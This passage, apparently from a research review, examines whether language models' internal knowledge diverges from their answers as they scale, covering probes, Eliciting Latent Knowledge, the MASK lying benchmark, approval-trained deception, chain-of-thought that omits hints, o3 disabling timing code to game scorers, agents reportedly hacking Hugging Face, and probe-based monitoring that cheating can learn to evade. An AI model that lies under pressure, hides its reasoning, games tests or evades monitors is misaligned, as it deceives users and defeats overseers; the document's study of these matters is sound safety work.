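|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 96.9 | 35.0 | 61.9 | 42.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 99.4 | 47.5 | 51.9 | 100.0 |
| 3 billion | 98.8 | 46.3 | 52.5 | 87.5 |
| 7 billion | 99.4 | 50.0 | 49.4 | 70.0 |
| 14 billion | 99.4 | 52.5 | 46.9 | 80.0 |
| 32 billion | 99.4 | 48.7 | 50.6 | 18.8 |
| 72 billion | 100.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 92.5 |

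Apart from a drop after the smallest model, the gap is flat. The probe had almost no room to improve, so better answers should have narrowed the gap, but the answers did not improve. With 80 questions, each answer accuracy is uncertain by about 11 points in either direction, so the study could have missed a modest change but not a large one.

The figures poorly fit Ding and Zhang's interpretation of the wrong answers as a return to common sense. A model that always followed common sense would get nearly all of these questions wrong, not half. Accuracy near 50 percent means that the model's answers had almost no connection to the right ones. The share of "Yes" answers also ranges from 19 to 100 percent, which looks more like a misplaced threshold that varies by model. Before post-training, the 7-billion-parameter model did almost as badly on questions where common sense is right (54 percent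 accuracy) as where it is wrong (49 percent).

When the researchers asked Qwen2.5-7B to choose between two labeled arrows, one from cause to effect and one the other way, it was right 98.8 percent of the time. When they asked directly whether one thing caused the other, it was right 26.3 percent of the time. The models with 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters showed the same pattern. The failure that persists across these sizes therefore depends on how the question is asked. Yes-or-no answers would still mislead anyone who relies on them, but the models can give the right answer when asked another way.

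It is also somewhat unclear what the probe detects. Each question comes in two versions, one asking whether the first thing causes the second and the other asking whether the second causes the first. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the labels partly coincide with the format of the question, so the probe could score well by recognizing the format. Their random-label control would not expose this, because it gives both versions the same label. When they trained a probe on one wording and tested it on another, its accuracy averaged 67 percent. Training a separate probe for each of five wordings restored accuracy, but the gap in the 7-billion-parameter model then ranged from 26 to 46 points.

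The researchers also used a separate set of controlled questions, based on short descriptions they wrote in which one thing directly causes another, the two share a cause, or they merely occur together. Qwen2.5-14B and its probe both answered every question correctly, so there was no gap between them on this set.

Neither study shows that habitual answers make the gap persist as models grow. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, the gap in Qwen3 models fell by more than half between 4 and 32 billion parameters.

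### Grammar in 101 languages

A gap can also stay small and flat because a model has little knowledge in the first place. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* compares the probabilities a model gives to sentences with its answers when asked which one is grammatical. It found this pattern in the rarest of the 101 languages it tested.

In the post-trained Gemma 3 models, the first method scored higher than the second by 22.8 points at 1 billion parameters and 3.8 points at 27 billion in the seven languages with the most text online. The difference fell from 19.8 to 4.4 points in the next 38 languages, but it barely changed in the 36 languages with the least text, from 3.5 to 4.7 points. In those 36 languages, even the largest model scored only 62 percent by the first method, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

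The gap can also close because the measure of knowledge gets worse. Post-training lowered the score of Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters from 85.6 to 76.1 percent when measured from its probabilities, but only from 84.4 to 82.3 percent when the model was asked. After post-training, it therefore scored 6 points higher when asked than its probabilities suggested.

The flat result in the rarest languages is therefore weak evidence that scale leaves the gap unchanged. If later models learn those languages well, the gap there may widen before it narrows. Something similar happened in the Gemma family, where unrecalled facts became more common while the models were still learning most of the facts.

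## Answers withheld because of training, pressure or instruction

Failing to recall a fact is different from recalling it and saying something else. Suppose a model gives the correct poverty rate when asked plainly, but states a much lower one in a press release for a politician. The model can evidently retrieve the figure, so something about the second request changed what it wrote. Thinking or a helpful passage often fixes a recall failure, whereas removing the pressure is enough to fix the error in the press release. Withholding learned in training is harder to detect, because the model may give the same wrong answer however neutrally someone asks.

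### A reporter that gives the answer people would believe

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) gave a theoretical reason in *Eliciting latent knowledge* to expect models to learn to withhold what they know, and to expect stronger models to do it more. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Part of the system, the predictor, uses a camera's view and a proposed series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people, then carries them out. Many of these plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine.

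To predict that video correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering in some form. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can train the reporter only on cases they understand, and hope it will also answer honestly in cases they don't.

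Two very different reporters would do equally well in training. A direct translator translates what the predictor represents about the diamond into human terms, while a human simulator answers with what a person watching the video would believe.

| What happens | What a viewer believes | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | It is there | Yes | Yes |
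| A clumsy theft in view of the camera | It is gone | No | No |
| A theft hidden by a tampered camera | It is there | No | Yes |

Training covers only the first two rows, where the viewer is right. If the viewers who label the training cases make mistakes, training favors the human simulator, because the simulator reproduces those mistakes.

A stronger system could make this worse just by finding more plans like the one in the last row. The predictor would represent more of the truth, but the simulator's answers would still be limited by what people can see. To use invented numbers, if the predictor represents the truth in 90 percent of cases and viewers are right in 80 percent, the gap is 10 points. If a stronger system's predictor represents the truth in 99 percent of cases, but its plans fool viewers often enough that they are right in only 60 percent, the gap is 39 points.

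### Whether honesty is simpler to learn

One reply is that honest reporting should be easier to learn. A direct translator only has to find a few human concepts, such as the diamond's position, in what the predictor already represents, whereas a human simulator needs a whole model of how people understand the world. If so, researchers could favor honesty by penalizing complexity during training.

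Christiano and colleagues answer that this advantage may disappear as the predictor grows. The simulator's complexity stays the same because it depends only on how people think. The translator's complexity depends on how far the predictor's concepts are from human ones. To count the people in a room, the translator might have to work from solid objects if the predictor is small, from molecules if it is larger, and from atoms or physical fields if it is larger still. Eventually translating becomes more complex than simulating, and the penalty favors the simulator. The researchers concede that this example is not very realistic and that the translator's complexity cannot grow forever, since the physical world has finite complexity.

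Penalizing computation may work better. The simulator has to repeat a person's reasoning about the whole scene for every question, while the translator can reuse the predictor's conclusions, and this saving may grow with the predictor's size. The method could still fail if human reasoning about the training cases takes little computation. Christiano and colleagues find this objection less damaging than their objections to other methods, and leave open whether well-chosen training cases would overcome it.

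The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a later proposal from a contest for solutions. It considers two situations that look identical on camera, but the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator must give the same answer in both, so the proposal rewards reporters whose answers are sensitive to what is really happening. However, a reporter could also tell the situations apart by some detail unrelated to the diamond, so the reward has to target the right difference.

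Christiano and colleagues identify a way honesty training could fail, but they don't estimate how often it will. They reject any method for which they can construct one plausible failure, because they want methods that work however capable models become. Experiments with probes give some reason for optimism. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false statements was more general in larger LLaMA-2 models, so a very simple translator worked better as the models grew. But people could easily check the statements in this experiment, and on such statements a direct translator, which reports what the model knows, agrees with a human simulator, which reports what a person would believe.

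### Separating belief from statement

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures withholding by comparing what a model says with and without pressure. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate was above 5 percent in 2020. The researchers first give the model a prompt that creates a reason to state something false. They then ask three neutral questions about the same fact, plus two indirect questions if it is a yes-or-no fact. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief, B. The answer under pressure is its statement, S.

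A second language model reads each response and records which version of the proposition it supports, and a program compares the results:

- The model lies if S differs from B.
- The model is inaccurate if B differs from the truth.

A model that sincerely repeats a misconception is inaccurate but honest. Many earlier tests count it as dishonest, which makes larger models look more honest only because they know more. Ren and colleagues labeled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4 percent of the time.

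*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six forms of pressure in its summary of the test. A prompt may push the model to misreport a well-known fact, defend a falsehood it has already told, invent statistics, continue a draft that contains false claims, or write disinformation. In the sixth form, the prompt gives the model private facts and encourages it to tell the user a false story. This form needs no neutral questions, because the prompt already contains the facts.

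Ren and colleagues tested 30 widely used models. Among ten whose lying rates they list, Grok 2 lied most often, in 63.0 percent of examples, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often, in 26.6 percent. None of the models they chart was openly honest in more than 46 percent of cases. In the rest, the models lied, evaded the question, refused to answer, or had no consistent belief.

These results need no probe, because the model itself gives the contradicting answer a moment later. They are good evidence that the answer was available, but weaker evidence about what the model was computing under pressure. Some of the "lies" may also reflect obedience. Several prompts ask for text meant for someone else, such as a press statement, so a model that follows instructions closely will produce falsehoods that a less obedient model would not. Changing hidden states with a technique called representation engineering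 partly improved honesty, so the behavior depends on internal activity that researchers can alter.

### Size and honesty under pressure

Across 27 models from five families, those trained with more compute were more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). If we take a model's answer to a neutral prompt as what it knows and its answer under pressure as what it says, the gap widens with scale. This is one of the few results showing a widening gap to include leading commercial models of the time.

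Part of this trend comes from how Ren and colleagues score honesty, though it is hard to tell how much. The score is one minus the share of all examples on which the model lies, so examples where the model has no consistent belief count as honest. Suppose two models each lie in 40 percent of the examples where they have a belief. If the smaller model has a belief in half of all examples, it lies in 20 percent of the total. If the larger has one in 90 percent, it lies in 36 percent of the total. The larger model gets a lower honesty score even though both lie equally often when they have a belief.

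Differences between companies also affect how often models lie. Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, was one of the largest open models at the time, yet it lied in 28.0 percent of examples, the second-lowest rate among the ten listed models. Ren and colleagues attribute high honesty scores more to design choices and post-training than to general ability. A fairer test of scale would compare models of several sizes from one family, using only facts on which every model has a consistent belief.

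Models that recognize a test as artificial could also distort the trend. Ren and colleagues had people write the prompts and avoided names like "John Doe" and "ABC Company", because a model might take such details as a sign that nobody will really be deceived. If larger models still recognize artificial scenarios more often than smaller ones do, they could behave either more or less honestly in the test than in ordinary use.

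A user's mistaken opinion is a gentler form of pressure. Ren and colleagues cite work by Perez and colleagues showing that models change their answers to suit different audiences. In Farquhar and colleagues' movie-review experiment, probes trained on labeled examples still found the right answer when the prompt included the opinion of someone named Alice, so an opinion in the prompt need not erase the right answer internally. But Alice was not the user, and the experiment did not test whether the model gave in to her opinion. To show that a model still knew the right answer when it gave in to a user, researchers would have to probe it on the questions where the user's opinion changed its answer.

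### Training for approval

The diamond example assumes that training on human judgments can teach a model to tell people what satisfies them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a simple version of this in *Machine Bullshit*, using two Llama models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without regard for truth. The researchers compared each model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a kind of post-training that rewards replies people rate highly. Here it rewarded users' immediate satisfaction.

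In the main experiment, the model is a shop assistant. It can see a list of product features, but the customer sees only prices. The customer wants a particular feature, and the researchers vary whether the cheapest product is listed as having it, listed as lacking it, or listed with no information about it. The table shows the percentage of cases in which Llama-3-8B claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

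| The feature in the assistant's table | Before the training | After the training |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5 | 97.8 |
| Unspecified | 20.9 | 84.5 |
| Absent | 11.8 | 67.9 |

After the training, the assistant told customers that the product had the feature in about two-thirds of the cases where its table showed otherwise. To test whether it had become confused, Liang and colleagues asked it a separate multiple-choice question about the feature and used the probability of its first token as a measure of its belief. They conclude that the training mostly weakened the model's tendency to report the truth, not its ability to identify it.

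They summarize the separation with a Bullshit Index:

index = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the model's belief, a probability from 0 to 1, and its claim, which is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". An index near 0 means claims closely follow beliefs or consistently reverse them, and an index near 1 means the two are nearly unrelated. The training raised the index by 0.285.

The index can rise even if the model still believes every statement it calls true more than any it doesn't. Suppose its beliefs in four statements are 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. If it calls only the first two true, r is 0.95 and the index is 0.05. If its threshold for saying "true" drops so that it also includes the third, r falls to 0.73 and the index rises to 0.27. Villuri and colleagues found a misplaced threshold of this kind in logic problems, but here the training moved it.

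The training seems to have weakened the link between the table and the claim, as well as moving the threshold for saying "yes". Before the training, the odds that Llama-3-8B would claim the feature were about 52 times higher when it was present than when it was absent. Afterwards, they were about 21 times higher. A uniform push toward "yes" would have left that ratio roughly unchanged.

The experiment supports Villuri and colleagues' conjecture that post-training can separate a model's answers from what it computes, although in their own logic task the bias toward YES existed before post-training. Its relevance to scale is limited because Liang and colleagues read beliefs from output probabilities, not hidden states, and did not compare the effect across model sizes. Asking models to think first also increased empty rhetoric and paltering (using true statements to mislead). Thinking helps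 models recall many facts they have trouble retrieving, but evidently it does not reliably make them more candid.

### Hints that the thinking leaves out

A model can also give an answer without mentioning what led to it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored option A, or an answer included in data attached to the question. They compared the model's answers with and without each hint and, where the hint had influenced the answer, checked whether the model mentioned it in its thinking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 did in 39 percent.

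Some hints were presented as coming from unauthorized access to the system. Claude mentioned the source of these hints 41 percent of the time, and R1 did so 19 percent of the time. Thinking that omitted a hint was longer on average than thinking that mentioned it, so the models were not leaving hints out to save space.

More training on hard math and programming problems made Claude mention hints more often at first, but the rate leveled off at 28 percent on MMLU and 20 percent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to choose those answers more than 99 percent of the time, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2 percent of the time. They often wrote an argument for the wrong answer instead.

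A model may have no usable internal record that the hint changed its answer, so an omission like this is not necessarily concealment. Sarfati and colleagues found that a probe detected the effect of news articles that a forecasting model's thinking did not mention, but detecting an effect is easier than identifying its cause. Anthropic's researchers point out that the questions in the hint experiments did not require written thinking, and that a model may be unable to avoid revealing its real reasoning on harder tasks. The study tested one model from each of two companies, so it can't show whether these omissions change with model size.

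### Reasoning without writing

Whether models must write down their reasoning on hard tasks depends on how much they can do without writing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to progress in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. A standard measure of that progress is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

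Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and one that always gives it 1/4 has a perplexity of 4.

The OpenAI researchers found that models with lower perplexity before post-training reason better without written thinking, and that some changes to architecture also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can give models more control over what their thinking shows. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but expect monitoring through written thinking to become harder as models grow more intelligent.

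draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers further evidence of the link with perplexity and asks all leading AI companies to publish their own figures. More broadly, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report from the UK AI Security Institute's testing that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

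This trend could narrow the gap between what models know and what they say while making the models less transparent. A model that solves a problem internally is more likely to give the right answer immediately, so its answers come closer to what a probe can read, but its written thinking reveals less of how it reached them. Growth in unwritten reasoning would therefore make withheld answers harder to catch, but it isn't evidence that models withhold more of them.

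### Whether models can report their own states

If models could report on their own internal states, researchers could ask them whether they were withholding something. The evidence that models can make such reports is mixed. In one experiment, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models can distinguish their own words from words that researchers had inserted into their replies. Some could, by drawing on a record of what they had earlier intended to write. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, generally did best. But results varied across models in complicated ways and depended on post-training, so they do not establish that self-knowledge grows with size.

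*LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection* reports that models can learn to predict some of their own behavior using facts about themselves that can't be derived from their training data. But models had trouble predicting anything that depended on a long output, such as a story they would write, and training them to introspect did not make them better at related tasks, such as coordinating with copies of themselves.

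Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, argue for a stricter definition of introspection, under which a model must learn about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. They asked models about their own sampling temperature. A model might guess that its temperature is high because its text looks erratic, but anyone reading the text could make the same guess. In their experiments, models could appear to introspect by a looser definition while failing the stricter one.

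The same standard applies to confessions. Ren and colleagues report that models which lied under pressure admitted it when asked, and take this as support for calling the statements lies. But a model can reread its statement, answer the factual question again and notice the contradiction. An outsider with the same two answers could notice it too. The confession therefore shows that the model can recognize a falsehood in its own text, but not whether it has any special access to why it wrote one.

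## What a widening gap would say about internal values

A model that lies under pressure and then gives the right answer a moment later can evidently have an answer available without using it. Some people worry that values work the same way. A model might represent what its users want and what would harm them, yet act against both. If the knowing-saying gap widened with scale, they argue, this problem would grow as models became more capable. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

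1. Language models often represent the right answer to a question.
2. Representing the right answer does not settle what a model says.
3. The connection between the two loosens as models grow.
4. Models represent values in much the same way as they represent facts.
5. Therefore, a model's values will constrain its behavior less as it becomes more capable.

A model's "values" can mean either its information about what people want or the goals that drive its own behavior. A model could have detailed information about what people want and no tendency to act on it. But if a model regularly acts against one of its supposed goals, that is a reason to doubt that it has that goal.

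### Understanding a wish without sharing it

By 2013, writers on AI safety were discussing this distinction using the example of a superintelligent machine that acts as a genie. Someone asks it to fulfill their values, and the result is a disaster. Skeptics objected that a machine too confused to understand the wish would also be too confused to be dangerous. The safety writers answered that the machine might understand the wish better than the person who made it, but would still pursue whatever goal its programmers gave it at the start, when they could not yet describe human values precisely. If the machine later discovered their mistake, it would have no reason to correct it.

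This example supports the idea that knowing what people value differs from being moved by it. It does not support the idea that values constrain behavior loosely, because the genie's goal controls its behavior tightly but is the wrong goal. In the example, programmers also write the goal by hand, whereas a language model gets its tendencies from training, which might teach it to act on human values as well as understand them.

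*A central AI alignment problem* (Soares, 2022) gives a reason to expect training to teach a system to understand its developers' goals more reliably than it teaches the system to adopt them. Many different tasks reward the same accurate ways of thinking, so training pushes a system toward general ability. It has no comparable push toward the developers' goals, because an able system can pursue almost any goal. Soares compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favored people who had more surviving descendants, and people eventually came to understand this, but they still invented condoms to avoid having children.

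Soares predicts that at some point a system's abilities will carry over to situations far outside its training while its good behavior breaks down. Until then, he expects models to improve on measures of alignment, and he treats correct answers to moral questions as little evidence for or against the prediction. A gradual change in the gap between what models know and what they say would therefore neither confirm nor refute it. Soares acknowledges that this lack of early evidence makes it hard to persuade skeptics soon enough.

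Others think alignment could instead generalize further than capabilities. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the debate, also presents this case. Its author traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise AI systems, and ends up mostly pessimistic.

### How well the premises hold

There is good evidence that models represent some answers they do not give, although probes overstate how many. There is even better evidence that representing an answer does not determine the output. But experiments that pushed hidden states along a truth direction showed that a representation can still strongly influence the output.

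The claim that the connection loosens with scale is much weaker. In most comparisons within a model family, the gap narrowed as models got larger. Models trained with more compute were less honest under pressure, but size may not be the only cause.

The comparison between facts and values is the weakest part of the argument. It clearly holds in one sense, because a model can represent the fact that a user would object to a plan as it represents any other fact. But whether the model avoids the plan depends on what its training rewarded. Training usually rewards a model for stating facts correctly. When a model can score higher by cheating than by failing honestly, however, training rewards it for acting against what it knows the user wants. The size of a gap about facts is therefore at best indirect evidence of how a model will behave when cheating earns a higher score.

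### Which causes of the gap would matter

A retrieval fault has little bearing on a model's values. Failing to recall who makes the Volvo B58, for example, does not mean the model is indifferent to the truth. The closest equivalent for values would be a model that loses track of what a user wants during a long task but respects it after a reminder.

A misplaced threshold would matter more in practice, but it would not show that the model had different values. The model might rank requests correctly from harmless to harmful but start refusing at the wrong point. It could be dangerous, or too cautious to be useful, until its developers moved the threshold.

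Unlike poor recall or a misplaced threshold, a learned preference for approved answers makes the model follow a standard other than the truth. Reminding the model of the facts would not help, since it already has them. A more capable model may also be better at predicting what people will approve of, which gives this preference more opportunities to affect its answers. A widening gap would support the argument about values only if researchers showed that such a preference caused the widening and ruled out poor recall and misplaced thresholds.

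### Recognizing harm and refusing

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of whether a model acts on a value it represents. They recorded hidden states in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, a few formatting tokens later. They focused mainly on the models' mistakes, which were accepting a harmful instruction or refusing a harmless one.

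The hidden states at the last token of the instruction mostly grouped by whether the instruction was harmful, regardless of the model's response, but those at the end of the prompt, a few tokens later, mostly grouped by whether the model was about to accept or refuse. When the model accepted a harmful request, its hidden state therefore tended to resemble those for other harmful requests at the first position and those for other accepted requests at the second.

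Zhao and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. Pushing the hidden states of harmless instructions along either direction made the models refuse. To tell the two apart, they added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, pushing along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction usually left it at "No".

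The change to "Certainly" is more informative, because a simple push toward refusing would not produce it. The unchanged "No" is harder to interpret, since "No" is also a typical start to a refusal. In a forum discussion of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers accept that the refusal direction may mainly make refusal words more likely rather than represent a decision to decline.

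Some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) weakened the refusal signal but left much of the harmfulness signal in place. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues report that training a model to accept harmful instructions left its internal harmfulness signal largely unchanged, even though the model now complied.

These results show that recognizing harm and refusing can occur separately, but they are causally connected, because strengthening the harmfulness signal produced refusals. The connection may depend on how developers train their models. *HARC* (2026) describes a training method that links the harmfulness and refusal directions, and reports that it improves safety without reducing general ability.

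A gap can even appear because a value is affecting the output. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025, *Circuits Updates*) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two answer options each, and it got all of them right. When they added a statement that the user intended to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 percent. Inside the model, signals for harm and refusal combined to reduce its attention to the correct option. Suppressing a single refusal signal raised accuracy to 93 percent.

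A model that deliberately chose the wrong option every time would score near zero, so an accuracy near 50 percent looks more like guessing than careful deception. Either way, the model's training against harm led it to give fewer right answers. If larger models did this more, the gap between what they know and what they say would widen because a value constrained their behavior more, which is the opposite of what the argument concludes.

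### Working out the right action and taking another

A gap between reasoning and action comes closer to the argument's conclusion than a gap between reasoning and speech. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured one using bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses among buttons that pay uncertain rewards. To do well, the player has to try unfamiliar buttons as well as press the ones that have paid best so far. A standard method, called UCB, balances the two by giving each button a score:

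score = average reward so far + a bonus that is larger for buttons tried less often

The researchers told the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 to write out this method, compute the scores and then act on them. In 87 percent of its written explanations, the model identified the button with the highest score. When its explanation was correct, the model still pressed that button only 21 percent of the time. In 58 percent of those cases, or 64 percent according to the paper's introduction, it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried.

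This large gap probably doesn't reflect a conflict of values. The prompt instructed the model to maximize its reward, and nothing suggests that it had another aim. A habit of choosing whatever has given high rewards so far would explain the result. When the researchers had the model try every button at the start, so that it no longer needed to explore, it performed almost as well as the standard method.

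Schmied and colleagues measured this gap in only one size of model, but they compared two bad habits across sizes, repeating frequent past choices and exploring too little. Scale mostly removed the first but only reduced the second. When a history of past choices contained many repetitions of one button, the 2-billion-parameter model chose that button 96 percent of the time, while the 27-billion-parameter model chose it 14 percent of the time. With ten buttons and 50 turns, the 27-billion-parameter model tried 65 percent of the buttons, the same as the 9-billion-parameter model, while the smallest model tried 40 percent.

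Training can strengthen the connection between reasoning and action without shrinking the gap in percentage points. *PaperGuide* (2026) uses a similar test with three options to compare Qwen2.5-7B with a 7-billion-parameter model trained to read scientific papers.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | PaperGuide-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps with correct reasoning | 13.7% | 16.5% |
| Steps with correct reasoning and correct action | 5.7% | 8.3% |
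| Steps with correct reasoning but wrong action | 8.0% | 8.2% |
| Correct actions among steps with correct reasoning | 41.6% | 50.3% |

The gap grew slightly, from 8.0 to 8.2 points, because the trained model reasoned correctly more often. But it also acted on its correct reasoning more often, in 50.3 percent of cases, up from 41.6 percent. A wider gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model's knowledge constrains its behavior less. Both models were still not far above the 33 percent expected from choosing randomly among three options.

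Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, tried to measure values separately from beliefs. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters, move through a small grid, collect a key and unlock a door to reach a goal. Probes estimated where the model represented itself as being. The researchers inferred how much the model valued each position from the moves it made, then calculated

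belief-action gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the move made

Both expected values use the position estimated by the probes. When the model reasoned before moving, the average gap fell from 0.467 to 0.268, even though the probes identified its position less precisely after the reasoning. So the better moves did not seem to come from a clearer internal picture of the grid.

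Before reasoning, the inferred values predicted only 29.2 percent of the model's moves, compared with 25 percent for guessing among four directions. After reasoning, they predicted 45.2 percent. Some of the initial gap may therefore reflect a poor estimate of what the model valued. Inferring values from behavior also limits what such a study can show about loose constraint, because the method selects the values that best explain the moves.

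Okcu and colleagues also tested what controls the model's choice. When they inserted a sentence claiming that the model's second-choice move was correct, it usually switched to that move, though less often when it strongly favored another. Pushing its hidden states along a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6 percent of cases, no more often than a random push did. The harmfulness direction had a much clearer effect on refusals than these directions had on moves.

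### Cheating that the model recognizes as cheating

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) provides the most direct evidence that a model can know what users want and act against it. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, gave OpenAI's o3 programming tasks with automatic scoring. In one task that required a fast program, o3 skipped the calculation, found the answer that the scoring software had already computed, and disabled part of the timing so that its program seemed almost instantaneous.

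METR then asked o3 ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, o3 reliably judged its exploits acceptable, so not all of the cheating went against its stated view of what users wanted.

On one task, METR added instructions to solve the problem in the intended way or not to cheat, and ran each version of the prompt 20 times. The model still planned to cheat in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, the model planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. It is unlikely to have done this simply because it failed to recall the user's wishes. A preference for high scores, learned in training that rewarded them, fits the results better, and METR considers its tests similar to that kind of training.

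The "no" came after the plan, however, so the model might have recognized the problem only when METR asked. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, addresses part of this doubt. Goodfire found a clear internal signal that accompanies this kind of cheating and built probes to detect it. The signal is evidence that the hidden states distinguish cheating from honest work, but it could represent the exploit without representing the user's objection to it.

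How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the task. METR found cheating in 0.7 percent of runs on one set of tasks, but more than 43 times as often on another, where the model could see the entire scoring function. METR had the impression that o3 cheated substantially more than earlier models, but had not measured the rate across models. More capable systems have also cheated. According to Goodfire, hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 while trying to work out how to cheat on an evaluation without getting caught.

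These studies don't establish a trend with model size. Zhao and colleagues studied three families without comparing sizes within them, Okcu and colleagues studied a single model, and the successive models METR studied differed in training as well as capability. To test the argument directly, researchers would have to compare several sizes of one model with the same post-training, measuring how often each recognizes that a user would object to an action, admits this when asked, and refrains from the action.

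### Why a narrow gap would not prove alignment

The same three measurements show why closing the gap between what a model knows and what it says would not be enough. Suppose a model can cheat on a task, and the user would object to the cheating.

| Model | Represents that the user would object | Admits it when asked | Refrains from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Openly cheating | Yes | Yes | No |
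| Secretly cheating | Yes | No | No |
| Unaware | No | No | No |

Only the secret cheat has a gap between what it knows and what it says. The open cheat and the unaware model also cheat, but they have no gap, and neither does the aligned model. On the task where o3 answered "no" ten times, it behaved like the open cheat. If scale turned secret cheats into open ones, the gap would close and users would be better informed, but the models would cheat just as much.

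A model's behavior could get worse even as the gap narrowed. An unaware model might start cheating openly as it learned more about its users and got better at finding exploits. Its answers to questions about right and wrong would improve, which is why Soares considers such answers weak evidence of alignment.

### Monitoring what the model does not say

More hopefully, if a model's hidden states contain a sign of harm or cheating that its output does not show, developers can watch for that sign and step in. Zhao and colleagues turned their harmfulness signal into a detector called Latent Guard. On harmful requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen2's refusals, it was 75 percent accurate, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3, a separate model built to detect unsafe text. Latent Guard also helped identify harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused.

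Reading hidden states can also reveal things that nobody thought to train a probe for. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe hidden states in words and another to reconstruct the states from the description. While auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they used this method to find cases where the model appeared to recognize that it was being tested but did not say so. They checked these findings with other methods, because a fluent description of a hidden state can still be wrong.

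Companies already use such signals. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes internal monitoring that starts with probes, followed by a model that reviews the activity, automated investigation and a human response. The later layers matter because serious misbehavior is rare. If 70 of 10,000 runs involve cheating, the 0.7 percent rate that METR found on one set of tasks, a probe that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest runs would flag 63 cheating runs and about 497 honest ones, so only about one alarm in nine would be correct.

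Anthropic made this kind of monitoring a priority because written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Some of Anthropic's monitors now rely on tools that read hidden states, but Lindsey writes that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) also cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers do not understand their limits well.

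Developers could also destroy the signal by training against it. METR warns that penalizing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating rewards cheating that the monitor misses. METR was discussing monitors that read a model's text, but penalizing a model whenever a probe detects cheating creates the same incentive. The model could learn to keep cheating while its hidden states no longer trigger the probe, and the measured gap would shrink because the probe had stopped working.
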